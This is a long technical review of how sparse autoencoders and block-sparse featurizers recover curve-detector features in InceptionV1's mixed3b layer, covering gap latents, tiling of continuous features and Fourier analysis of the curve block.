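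Fel and colleagues argue that the whole family belongs to one continuous feature, and they agree that SAE latents fill most of the gaps. Their radial plot might be a second observation of this result, but it's uncertain whether the plot comes from a new SAE. They credit the latents to Gorton but label them as TopK, and Gorton's SAEs used a sparsity penalty.

### The double-curve neuron

Neuron 359 of mixed3b is one of the double-curve neurons. The 2020 team had suspected it was polysemantic, and it is a natural candidate for superposition. Gorton looked up the three latents with the largest weights into it. Two are ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, which Gorton calls the left and right curves. The third responds to both orientations, much like the neuron.

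Gorton suspected that the leftover double-curve latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and those of the two single-curve latents rose. The stronger penalty may have corrected a mistake by the default SAE. Alternatively, the penalty may give a lower loss to any code without a double-curve latent, whether or not the network has a double-curve feature.

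A small example shows how the penalty acts. Take three neurons. The first is the double-curve neuron, the second also responds to left curves and the third also responds to right curves. A left curve gives the activation vector (0.71, 0.71, 0) and a right curve gives (0.71, 0, 0.71). An SAE can rebuild the left curve perfectly with a double-curve latent that points along the first neuron and a left-curve latent that supplies the rest. It can also do so without the double-curve latent:

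| Double-curve latent | Left-curve latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.35 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each of the table's three rows is a different dictionary, because the direction of the left-curve latent changes to keep the reconstruction perfect. The penalty is smallest when the double-curve latent is gone. From the top row to the bottom, the double-curve latent shrinks and the single-curve latent grows, which is the pattern Gorton found.

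In this example, even a tiny λ makes the last row the best one. The leftover latent in the default SAE would then be a sign that training had stopped short of the best code, or that real curves vary in ways the example leaves out, which fits the suspicion of a failure. But the argument omits how the network uses these neurons. Later layers might use the first neuron by itself, as a signal that there is a curve at one of the two orientations. The activation vectors and the table would still be exactly the same. An SAE receives only the activation vectors, so it can't distinguish these cases at any λ.

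The trend does count against another explanation, that the latent represents left and right curves occurring together. In the example, a position with both curves would have the vector (1.41, 0.71, 0.71). Two single-curve latents need a total activity of 2 to reconstruct it, while one latent for the combination needs only 1.73. This difference matters more as λ increases, so a latent for the combination should not shrink, but the latent for neuron 359 did.

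The ordinary shrinkage caused by a sparsity penalty could also explain part of the decline. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of how well SAEs recover features, measured this shrinkage directly and confirmed that it is why TopK did better than a penalty in its tests. The growth of the single-curve latents is more convincing than the decline, because shrinkage lowers all activations and so can't explain it.

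The result comes from only three SAEs, one for each value of λ. Three values in random order fall steadily one time in six, so the trend could be chance, and repeated runs at each setting would help. The maximum activation is also a fragile measure because it depends on one position in one image. A more informative test would show the three SAEs drawn curves at each of the two orientations and record which latents respond. If the double-curve latent still fires alone on some curves when λ is high, neither single-curve latent accounts for those curves. If it always fires alongside a single-curve latent, it is probably redundant.

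The experiment is good evidence that the 5×5 branch contains enough information to tell the two kinds of curve apart, which neuron 359 alone could not have shown. It is much weaker evidence that the network itself treats them as two separate features.

### From examples to a general result

Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and believes its examples are representative, but doesn't try to show this systematically. With the settings in the table, the five SAEs have 2,944 latents in total. The paper illustrates one from each layer, a selection of the curve detectors and the three latents behind neuron 359. Readers can't tell from these examples whether most latents are interpretable or only a small minority are.

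A few good examples are enough to support the claims as worded, which are that *some* interpretable latents have no counterpart among the neurons and that *some* polysemantic neurons split into simpler parts. Later papers have tended to state the result more broadly. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), for instance, cites Gorton for the statement that SAEs can explain the features that deep convolutional networks learn. Supporting that broader claim would require a count, preferably by people who don't know whether each item they judge is a latent, a neuron or a random direction.

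Three tests needed to show that a latent is a feature of the network are missing, and more examples of the same kind would not replace them. First, Gorton did not train several SAEs with the same settings and different random starting weights, so the new curve detectors might have other orientations in another run. The extra SAEs for neuron 359 don't test this, because their λ differs too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists the starting weights among the things that affect which latents reappear, along with the dictionary's width and the training objective.

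There is also no control using an SAE trained on a network with random weights. Such an SAE might yield some latents that respond to curves, because curves are common in photographs. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the clean tuning comes from what InceptionV1 learned.

Finally, the paper doesn't test whether the latents have causal effects. One could remove a gap latent's contribution from the activation vector and see whether the layers after mixed3b respond differently to curves at that orientation. Interpretable latents don't always pass such tests. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that up to 77% of the features a poor SAE had recovered by correlation were causally inert. The figure was 9% for an excellent SAE, and some of the inert latents had directions that matched almost perfectly.

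### Later layers and other networks

Bozoukov extended the work to the next five layers of InceptionV1, mixed4a to mixed4e, in a workshop paper at the computer vision conference CVPR 2025. The main question was whether branches specialise, with features of one kind gathering in the branch with one filter size. Each SAE took a whole layer as input, so it could represent features that span several branches.

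The SAEs were TopK SAEs, which the paper calls *k*-sparse, with 32 active latents for each vector. They had 16 times as many latents as the layer had neurons, or 8,192 latents for the 512 neurons in mixed4b. Bozoukov chose this design to reduce the number of dead latents, which seldom or never become active. Each SAE was trained on about a billion vectors, taken from the 10 positions in each image with the largest activations. This selection was stricter than Gorton's, which only made large activations more likely to be sampled.

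Bozoukov also tied the encoder to the decoder, so each latent uses the same direction to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. This helps reduce dead latents but has a drawback when directions overlap. In the toy code with three features in two neurons, the formula for A subtracts neuron 2, even though A doesn't activate neuron 2. A tied latent can't do this subtraction, so A's latent is positive whenever C is present and relies on the TopK step to set it to zero.

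Bozoukov's results are also examples. The latents concentrated in the 5×5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c tend to respond to animals in a particular pose or part of the image, such as animals facing left. In mixed4d and mixed4e, they respond more to particular species. Colour latents in mixed4d draw heavily on the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov also traced a path from latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to one for animal faces in mixed4c, and from there to latents for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in mixed4d. One of the tracing methods the paper describes is a causal intervention on a whole activation vector, not on a single latent. It deletes the vector and checks which vector in the next layer changes most.

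The evidence for branch specialisation is hard to judge because the paper doesn't specify how it calculated "total norm". The mixed4c latent for animal faces has around 40% of its total norm in the 5×5 branch, which contains 64 of the layer's 512 neurons, or 12.5%. If the 40% is a share of the summed weights, the latent is clearly concentrated in that branch. If it is a ratio of lengths, as the word "norm" suggests, a random direction would have about 35% there, since √(64/512) ≈ 0.35, and the latent would be hardly specialised.

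None of this tests the curve result, because Bozoukov did not train on mixed3b or use drawn curves, and later layers have no comparable family of neurons with known gaps. The same method would still be useful on mixed3b. A TopK SAE has no penalty on total activity (λ) and doesn't shrink activations, so it would show whether the double-curve latent disappears without that penalty. Training on all 480 neurons would show whether the gap latents still appear when the SAE also receives input from the other branches.

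No study appears to have repeated Gorton's experiment on the early layers of another convolutional network. Work on other convolutional networks has had different aims. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional classifier, on photographs of aircraft and applied an SAE to its final stage, where features are likely to be much closer to whole aircraft than to curves.

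*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) is more relevant because it compares latents directly with neurons. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network is convolutional, with 32 neurons per board square in each layer. The researchers trained separate SAEs for each layer and inspected the latents by hand. For every interpretable latent they identified, a single neuron did the same job about as well or better.

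The researchers compared latents that represent the player's moves with neurons using the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it catches. The latents scored 5.9% lower than the neurons on average. Linear probes trained on all the neurons to predict the right answer also did no better than single neurons, which suggests that the SAEs had not simply failed to find a better direction for these features. Single neurons already represented the moves, just as single neurons in InceptionV1 represent curves at the ten preferred orientations.

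## Why a sparse autoencoder cuts a continuous feature into slices

The curve latents that Gorton found in the gaps between neurons' preferred orientations may not correspond to separate detectors in InceptionV1. The network may instead represent curve orientation as one continuous feature, whose activation vectors trace a closed loop as the curve rotates. An SAE with spare latents can then lower its loss by spreading more of them around the loop, each active on one stretch of it. This is called tiling. Some of those latents will peak at orientations where no neuron does, whether or not the network has separate detectors for those orientations.

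Chris Olah, a member of the 2020 team, described the ambiguity in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. Each value of a continuous feature has its own direction, so the feature is equivalent to an infinite collection of ordinary one-direction features, none of them privileged. A researcher can pick out the direction for a 20-degree curve, but the direction for 21 degrees would be just as valid. Olah thought it more natural to speak of one feature when inputs between two values also have representations between them. Curve orientation seems to qualify, since the neurons' responses rise and fall smoothly as an image rotates.

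### The cost of rebuilding a circle

The simplest continuous feature is a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions, where a curve at orientation φ has the activation vector (cos φ, sin φ). Give an SAE *n* directions of length 1, evenly spaced around the circle at intervals of *d* = 2π/*n* radians, and suppose it rebuilds every vector exactly from the two nearest directions. For a vector between the directions at 0 and *d*, the two latents must be

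*z*₁ = sin(*d* − φ)/sin *d*
*z*₂ = sin φ/sin *d*

The sparsity penalty is λ times their sum, which simplifies to

*z*₁ + *z*₂ = cos(φ − *d*/2)/cos(*d*/2)

This is 1 when the vector lies along one of the directions and largest halfway between them. Averaged over all orientations, it is

tan(*d*/2)/(*d*/2)

The last column of the table gives the cosine of the angle between neighbouring directions, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

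| Latents | Spacing | Average total activity | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.013 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.003 | 0.98 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, so only the penalty changes the loss. The activity can't fall below 1, and the excess over 1 is roughly π²/(3*n*²), so doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of it. Adding slices always lowers the loss, even though the data contain the same single circle.

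The calculation also implies that if the existing latents were unevenly spaced, a spare one would go into the widest gap. Over a gap of width *d*, the excess activity totals 2 tan(*d*/2) − *d*, which grows roughly with the cube of the width. Adding a direction in the middle of a 72-degree gap reduces the excess by about nine times as much as adding one in the middle of a 36-degree gap. If ten latents copied the ten curve neurons, the next few would go into the widest gaps between them, which is consistent with Gorton's result even if there are no undiscovered detectors.

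However, the circle assumes that activation vectors are equally long at every orientation. On the earlier bell-curve figures, the neurons on either side of a 72-degree gap each respond at 0.14 at its midpoint, while those around a 36-degree gap respond at 0.61. Replacing two latents that copy those neurons with one latent along the diagonal would reduce activity by 0.08 at the midpoint of the wide gap and by 0.36 at the midpoint of the narrow one, so the narrow gap would get a diagonal latent first. Whether the circle or the bell curves better describe mixed3b depends on how strongly other neurons, such as the double-curve ones, respond inside the gaps. Measuring the length of the activation vector for drawn curves at each orientation would show which is closer.

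### Trained SAEs on a circle

Two groups have checked whether training finds such solutions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with two and with ten latents on points from a circle. With two latents, the SAE had to use both for every point and shift the circle with its bias, because latents can't be negative. This makes the sparsity penalty high, since exact reconstruction with two latents takes an average activity of at least 2. With ten, the directions spread out around the circle and only some were active at each point. Engels and colleagues concluded that there is "no natural/canonical choice" of directions in this case.

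Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, repeated the exercise with more autoencoder sizes. In their plots for 4, 8 and 24 latents, each latent fires on a shorter arc as the number of latents grows. The total loss fell slightly with each added latent and levelled off after the circle had taken up dozens of them. The paper also raises an alternative explanation for Gorton's result from the year before.

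### When slices crowd out rare features

Michaud and colleagues were mainly worried about what an SAE leaves out while it slices. They treat training as a problem of dividing *N* latents among the features of a layer. If feature *i* is present in a fraction *p*ᵢ of the data and receives *n*ᵢ latents, the total loss is

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ)

where *L*ᵢ is the average loss on that feature when it is present. This assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular sets of dimensions, which the authors admit is not true of real networks.

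For a feature that is either off or on at strength 1, the loss is 1 without a latent and λ with one. A second latent doesn't lower the loss further, so an SAE with *N* latents for a layer of such features would give one latent to each of the *N* most common. For a continuous feature, each additional latent lowers the loss a little. On the ideal circle, going from eight latents to nine lowers it by about 0.012λ. With λ = 0.1, which Michaud and colleagues used in their toy experiments, the ninth latent lowers the average loss more than a latent for a new on-off feature would only if the new feature is more than about 750 times rarer than the circle.

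To see what happens in very wide dictionaries, they assumed that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature falls as *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as *n*^−β. A small β means that the loss keeps creeping down as latents accumulate on one feature. If α is less than β, the number of features that receive any latent grows in proportion to *N*. If β is less than α, it grows only as

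*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide would cover only about five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was continuous and the rest were on-off, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Nobody knows which case holds for real networks. Michaud and colleagues put α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents fire in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma. But the slopes they measured lie between −0.57 and −0.74, and their formula gives the slope as −(1+α), so α would be negative and crowding out would be impossible. They also estimate α at 0.07 to 0.34 from the rate at which language models improve with size, but they call this estimate highly speculative. They measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which took up at least 10,000 latents without levelling off.

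On this account, curve orientation by itself looks harmless, because a circle would take only a few dozen latents from a large dictionary. The avoidable part of the loss on a circle falls as 1/*n*², which corresponds to β = 2, well above any of these estimates of α. But curves in photographs also vary in radius, thickness and contrast, and a feature with several continuous coordinates could take up many more latents.

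### When the strength varies

The best evidence against this account comes from the same paper. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, instead of fixing it at 1, their SAEs stopped slicing. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle, which spans two dimensions. They consider this geometry more realistic because a feature can be present weakly or strongly. Engels and colleagues had already seen this kind of variation in the language model GPT-2, where the loop for the days of the week is closer to a cone whose radius reflects intensity.

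The ideal derivation doesn't predict this. If a vector doubles in length, both its latents can double too, so sixteen slices should still incur a smaller penalty than four at any length. But a trained SAE computes its latents in one step, and such an encoder can't produce the ideal code.

A ReLU latent is active where a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains that the latent is therefore active on one side of a flat boundary, which is a straight line in two dimensions. With eight latents on the unit circle, each should be active up to 45 degrees on either side of its direction, and a line 0.71 from the origin cuts off that arc. On a circle of radius 2, the same line cuts off 69 degrees on either side, so about three latents fire for each vector instead of two. A vector of length 0.5 doesn't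 reach any of the lines, so no latent fires.

A threshold of zero avoids the problem, because a line through the origin cuts off the same half of the circle at every strength. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, then rebuild every vector exactly, with the average activity shown in the table's top row. Adding more latents doesn't reduce that activity, because any exact code of this kind has an average activity of at least 4/π (about 1.273) times the average strength. This probably explains why training stopped at two latents per dimension.

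*AbsTopK* (2025) describes an SAE's encoder as one step of an iterative search for a sparse code. More steps would take more computation and give more accurate codes. The derivation on the circle in effect assumes that the search has converged.

The plateau may also depend on the type of SAE. Michaud and colleagues observed it with ReLU latents and with JumpReLU, a variant that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Both compare each latent with a fixed number, whereas TopK compares latents with each other. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form of TopK that has no bias, so doubling the input doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Which latents are active then depends only on orientation, so slicing remains possible when the strength varies.

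Gorton's SAEs used ReLU, and curves in photographs vary in strength (neuron 379 mostly fires weakly), so the toy result makes it puzzling that Gorton found latents in the gaps between the ten curve neurons. If those neurons fully represented curves, the natural equivalent of the four-latent solution would be ten latents that copied them, with none in the gaps. Ten would be enough because a neuron's activation is never negative and so needs no latent pointing the other way.

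One explanation is that the layer contains something more at those orientations, perhaps in the double-curve neurons. Another is that the real feature has a more complicated shape than a cone in two dimensions, because with bell-shaped responses it bends through as many dimensions as there are curve neurons. Michaud and colleagues say they don't know how an SAE would treat such a feature. One could test the second explanation by simulating ten bell-shaped neurons with realistic gaps and varying strength, training a ReLU SAE on them, and checking whether latents appear in the gaps. If they did, Gorton's plots would not be evidence of separate detectors.

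### Near-identical latents in mixed3b

Michaud and colleagues also looked for slicing in InceptionV1. They trained a ReLU SAE with 7,680 latents on all 480 neurons of mixed3b, or 16 latents per neuron. For each latent, they found the other latent with the most similar direction. If many latents shared one continuous feature, neighbours on it should point in nearly the same direction. A "meaningful fraction" of the latents had a very similar nearest neighbour. This was uncommon in SAEs for Gemma. In one of those SAEs, the researchers checked the latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, and that neighbour was always dead.

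This evidence is suggestive, but duplicated latents would produce it too. If two latents have the same direction, activating one at strength 1 gives the same reconstruction and total activity as activating both at strength 0.5, so a penalty on total activity does little to prevent duplicates. Michaud and colleagues mention this possibility but do not rule it out.

The measurement also covers every latent, not just those that respond to curves. On a flat circle, it would take 26 slices for neighbours to have a cosine above 0.97, and Gorton's main dictionary for mixed3b was only a tenth of the size. Testing on drawn curves could distinguish the two explanations, at least for the curve latents. Slices of one feature should peak at slightly different orientations and become most active in turn as the curve rotates, whereas duplicates should have the same tuning curve.

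### Capture and tiling

Slicing is only one way for an SAE to represent a continuous feature. Bhalla and colleagues contrast it with "capture", in which a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point of the feature. The group may need no more latents than the number of dimensions the feature occupies. A position on a circle can be given by one coordinate, but the circle occupies two dimensions, so two latents may capture it. The position can be read from both latents' values together, but neither value means much alone.

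Tiling takes two forms in their account. In shattering, each latent covers its own patch and seldom fires with the others. In dilution, several latents fire at every point, the active set changes gradually along the feature, and there are far more latents than dimensions overall. The ideal sixteen-latent code for a circle is close to shattering, since only two latents are active at a time. The ten curve neurons also tile orientation, as do cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at different angles. Tiling can therefore come from the network itself as well as from the SAE.

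Bhalla and colleagues prove that a sparse autoencoder captures a feature if the reconstruction error is small, some group of latents spans exactly the feature's dimensions, and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a two-dimensional feature, the limit on the cosine between directions is 1/3. A dictionary with eight slices around a circle far exceeds this limit, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.71. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that picks latents one at a time, each time fitting what remains. Bhalla and colleagues note that a trained encoder may fall short of this.

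To test SAEs on data whose features were known, the researchers built artificial data from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each kind came in six variants, giving 48 features in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points from four features. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these data points, varying *k*, the number of latents active at once, from 3 to 25. To measure how well an SAE captured each feature, they kept only a few latents for that feature and checked how much of it those latents could rebuild.

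With a low *k*, the SAE broke features up across unrelated groups of latents, and with a high *k*, it spread each feature over many redundant ones. Capture was best in between, at a value Bhalla and colleagues put near *k* = 4. That value is hard to reconcile with their definition, because four features in each data point would then get an average of one active latent each. In any case, with the features held constant, the form a continuous feature took depended on the experimenter's choice of *k*.

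The benchmark provides little evidence about varying strength, because each circle in it has a fixed radius. It also doesn't include InceptionV1. Bhalla and colleagues studied a real network, the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE. They found dilution, meaning that rebuilding a continuous feature took many more latents than it had dimensions, and individual latents responded to limited stretches of it. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the company where most of the researchers work, gives temperature as an example. One latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat, so each label is accurate but covers only part of the range.

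### Putting the slices back together

If latents are slices, one way to find those that belong to the same feature is to group latents with similar directions. Engels and colleagues put two circles in perpendicular planes, trained an SAE with 64 latents and grouped the latents by the angles between them, which recovered the circles almost perfectly. But slices on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and in Llama, grouping by direction did not put the latents of one feature together.

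Bhalla and colleagues therefore look at which latents fire together. They record each latent as *s* = 1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. It gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ + Σᵢ *h*ᵢ *s*ᵢ)

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* fires. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly latents *i* and *j* depend on each other after accounting for all the other latents. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to. The coupling is a better measure than plain correlation because two latents can be correlated merely because both are correlated with a third.

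A standard clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign. Mostly positive couplings suggest that the SAE represents the feature by capture, mostly negative ones by shattering, and a mixture by dilution. With sixteen slices on the ideal circle, only the 16 neighbouring pairs out of 120 fire together, so most couplings should be negative. Finally, Bhalla and colleagues test whether each group's activity is confined to a few dimensions.

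On the artificial data, the groups matched the true features well, most cleanly when *k* was between about 8 and 16. In Llama, the method recovered features for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had been looking for. There is less evidence on how it compares with other ways of grouping, because that comparison covers only three latents for each of three features. In that comparison, a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, worked about as well. The authors regard regrouping as a workaround, and Goodfire has since introduced dictionaries made of small subspaces instead of single directions.

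Applied to mixed3b, the method could show whether the gap latents and the copies of known curve neurons form one group. It would be less useful for deciding whether the network has one curve feature or many detectors. The couplings depend only on which latents fire together, so separate detectors with overlapping tuning curves would produce the same couplings as slices of a single feature.

### Why another run may cut elsewhere

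Tiling may also explain why SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents, as researchers have found in other networks. On the ideal circle, rotating all the directions by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so the random starting weights determine where the cuts fall. Bhalla and colleagues argue that these different dictionaries are equally valid descriptions of one shape. When they compared different types of SAE on Llama, the individual directions matched poorly, but the latents of different SAEs gave similar coordinates for points from one continuous feature.

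If a circle is finely cut, shifting the slices can explain only small mismatches between runs. Suppose two runs each cut the circle into sixteen evenly spaced directions, and the second run's directions fall exactly halfway between the first's. Each direction still has a cosine of 0.98 with its nearest counterpart. With eight directions the cosine is 0.92, and with four it is 0.71. Larger mismatches in a finely cut circle would need another cause, such as a different number of slices or a feature with more dimensions.

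Mixed3b is also less symmetrical than the circle because its curve neurons peak at ten particular orientations. A latent that copies one of these neurons is a natural solution in any training run. If the gap latents are slices, retraining the SAE should produce the copies at the same orientations again, while the orientations of the latents in the wide gaps should vary more.

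## The curve family as one continuous feature

If the curve latents are slices of one continuous feature, a method that handles the whole family at once should suit the layer better than a list of separate detectors. Gorton tried this on InceptionV1 in 2024 by training a dictionary on rotated copies of each image, which makes it possible to recognise latents that respond to the same pattern at different orientations. In 2026 Fel and colleagues, working on the same model, replaced single latents with blocks of latents and found that one block stayed active at every curve orientation. They concluded that the curve neurons all read from one continuous feature. This is good evidence that one block can describe the whole family, but ten separately tuned neurons would produce nearly the same measurements.

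### A dictionary trained on rotated images

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) adapts a variant of the SAE called a crosscoder. A crosscoder reads from and writes to several layers of a network, so its latents are shared between layers (note in the Transformer Circuits Thread). Gorton used transformed copies of the image in place of the layers.

The transformations were 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, each with and without a mirror flip, giving 32 versions of each image. Gorton chose positions in the original image, tracked each one through the transformations, and recorded the activation vector of mixed3b there in all 32 versions. The encoder receives only the vector from the original image, but the decoder must predict all 32, so each latent has 32 directions instead of one. If a latent fires on a curve at 20 degrees, its other directions predict the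 layer's response to that curve at 42.5 degrees, 65 degrees and so on. The loss still combines squared error with a penalty on activity.

Gorton compares two latents by reordering the 32 directions of one as if its image had been rotated or flipped, then taking the highest cosine similarity over all 32 reorderings. Two latents for the same pattern at different orientations can therefore score close to 1 even if their directions for the original image are perpendicular.

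Gorton mapped the latents so that similar ones sit near each other, and they formed clusters that largely match the families in the 2020 catalogue. One cluster, "divots and corners", changes gradually from angular shapes to curved ones. The map from an ordinary SAE trained on all of mixed3b showed some structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but less distinct borders between families.

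The two maps are not directly comparable, because Gorton used plain cosine similarity for the SAE, which may make curve latents at 0 and 180 degrees look unrelated. Some of the improvement could therefore come from how the latents were compared rather than from the new dictionary. Gorton had earlier compared latents from ordinary SAEs in a similar way, using their activations on transformed images, but the paper leaves out the results.

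The clusters are also weaker evidence about the network than they may seem. Let *r*(θ) be the layer's typical response to a curve at orientation θ. A latent that fires at 0 degrees has the directions *r*(0), *r*(22.5), *r*(45) and so on, while one that fires at 45 degrees has *r*(45), *r*(67.5), *r*(90) and so on. Shifting the second list by two places makes it match the first, however unevenly the layer's neurons cover the circle. A high score therefore means that the same kind of image, rotated, excites both latents. This helps sort latents into families automatically, but it doesn't show that the network treats a family as a unit.

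The 32 directions of a single latent are more informative about the layer, because comparing them shows how the layer's response changes as the image turns. The response returned to its starting point only after 360 degrees for curve latents, but after 180 degrees for a line latent, as expected, since a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line. The same comparison could be applied to the gaps, although steps of 22.5 degrees make it a coarse test. If mixed3b responded almost identically to two orientations inside a gap, their directions would nearly coincide.

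The crosscoder relates the latents for different orientations to each other, but it keeps them separate, and the sparsity penalty still applies to each one individually. Gorton also mentions evidence that the curve latents form a manifold, but cites a social media post for it.

### Blocks in place of single directions

Fel and colleagues changed the dictionary itself with block-sparse featurizers, which divide the latents into equal-sized blocks and limit the number of active blocks rather than active latents. Each latent in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. An active block therefore represents a position in a small subspace, whereas an active SAE latent represents only a strength along one direction.

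On an ideal circle, a curve at orientation φ and strength *s* has the activation vector (*s* cos φ, *s* sin φ). A block with two perpendicular directions can rebuild every such vector exactly. The length of its code gives the strength, and the ratio of its two coordinates gives the orientation. Only one block is ever active, so dividing the circle into more slices would not make the code sparser.

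For InceptionV1, the researchers used the Grassmannian version of the method, which works as follows:

1. Scale the activation vectors so that their typical length is √*d*, where *d* is the number of neurons.
2. Give each block *b* directions of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other. Compute the vector's coordinate along each of them and multiply by γ, a single learned number that all blocks share. These *b* numbers are the block's code, *z*.
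3. Compute the length of each block's code, |*z*|.
4. Keep the *k* blocks with the longest codes and set the others to zero.
5. Add up the directions of the remaining blocks, weighted by their coordinates, to get the reconstruction.

Training adjusts the directions and γ to lower the squared reconstruction error. An additional term trains the next *k* blocks to reconstruct what the chosen blocks missed. Every 20 steps, the procedure makes the directions within each block exactly perpendicular again, because they drift slightly.

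There is no ReLU, because it would rule out negative coordinates and confine each block to a wedge of its subspace. Step 4 depends only on the length of a block's code, and rotating the block's directions within their subspace doesn't change that length. The individual latents of a block are therefore arbitrary, and only the subspace as a whole has meaning.

Fel and colleagues derive the block rule from a model of the data. Suppose that each feature has its own subspace, that it is present with probability π, and that when present it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume *V*. If the activations also contain Gaussian noise of variance τ², the most probable code is the one that minimises

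½|*x* − *x̂*|² + τ² ln((1 − π)*V*/π) × (number of active blocks)

The volume *V* grows with the number of dimensions, so a larger block must improve the reconstruction by more to be worth activating. The derivation justifies counting blocks if a layer is built this way, but whether InceptionV1 is built this way is an empirical question.

### Tests on known shapes

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data with 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half the features were straight segments and half curved shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point was the sum of four features. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted its presence and measured R², the share of the variance in the feature's contribution that this one block reproduced.

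The three versions of the block method scored between 0.93 and 0.97 on average. An oracle given the true subspaces scored 0.99, and a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. Two other recent methods with multidimensional units scored 0.71 and 0.38, and their scores rose to 0.85 and 0.88 when Fel and colleagues modified them to select blocks and add up their contributions.

The SAE scored low more because it spread information across latents than because it lost information. The test allowed it only as many latents per feature as the feature has dimensions, which is two for a circle. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with four latents spaced 45 degrees apart, whose values can be negative, as in this test, and reconstructs each point exactly from the nearest two. All four latents together explain all of the circle's variance, but the best two explain only 64% of it.

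The data also match the method's assumptions, and the scores come from the best settings in a sweep. One version did best with four active blocks, the true number of features in each data point, but nobody knows that number for a real layer.

Later work has found that blocks often fail to keep a feature whole. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained the Grassmannian version on a similar collection of shapes and got a mean R² of 0.77. An SAE of the same size scored 0.36, or 0.65 after they regrouped its latents by how they fired together. When they made some features tend to occur together, the regrouped SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the block method's stayed at 0.77. This advantage matters because features in photographs are seldom independent.

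Some shapes split between two blocks, which covered nearly perpendicular parts of the shape. This happened even with exactly as many blocks as features, and every feature split when eight blocks were active instead of four. Jerpelea and Ananthram don't fully understand why, but they suspect that two blocks start to learn the same feature early in training and then specialise in whatever the other misses. Their remedy makes overlapping blocks compete so that only one stays active, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

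They found splitting in real networks too. Most features were spread over several blocks in both DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images to captions. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see a feature's causal effect.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, address the same weakness by using the outlines of labelled objects during training. They also tested whether the method helped with categories whose labels they had withheld. In DINOv3, the single block they selected for each withheld category detected 66% of the image crops containing that category, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A block method with the same kind of supervision, but without their choice of starting directions and adaptive weighting, detected 59%. These responses concern networks other than InceptionV1, and nobody appears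 to have repeated the curve experiment there.

### The curve block and its Fourier modes

For that experiment, Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions and used drawn curves like those in the 2020 study. One block stayed active at all orientations, which is notable because blocks often split features in other tests. On a radial plot, this block fills the whole circle, while the neurons and the SAE latents that Gorton described appear as separate petals.

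As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activation vector, *m*(θ), travels around a closed loop. The researchers described the shape of this loop by its Fourier modes. Any smoothly varying quantity that depends on an angle and returns to its starting value after a full turn can be written as a constant plus a sum of waves. The first wave rises and falls once per turn, the second twice, and so on. For a vector, each wave has vector coefficients:

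*m*(θ) = *m*₀ + Σω (*a*ω cos ωθ + *b*ω sin ωθ)

Here ω is the number of the mode (1, 2, 3 and so on). The vectors *a*ω and *b*ω normally span a plane, in which mode ω goes around an ellipse ω times while the curve turns once. A loop with only the first mode lies in a plane, like the ideal circle. The second mode repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned upside down. The third repeats every 120 degrees. A mode's share of the variance is |*a*ω|² + |*b*ω|² divided by its total over all modes.

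The first three modes accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance in the block's response, or 89% together. Each mode needs two dimensions, so the loop occupies at least six and is far from flat.

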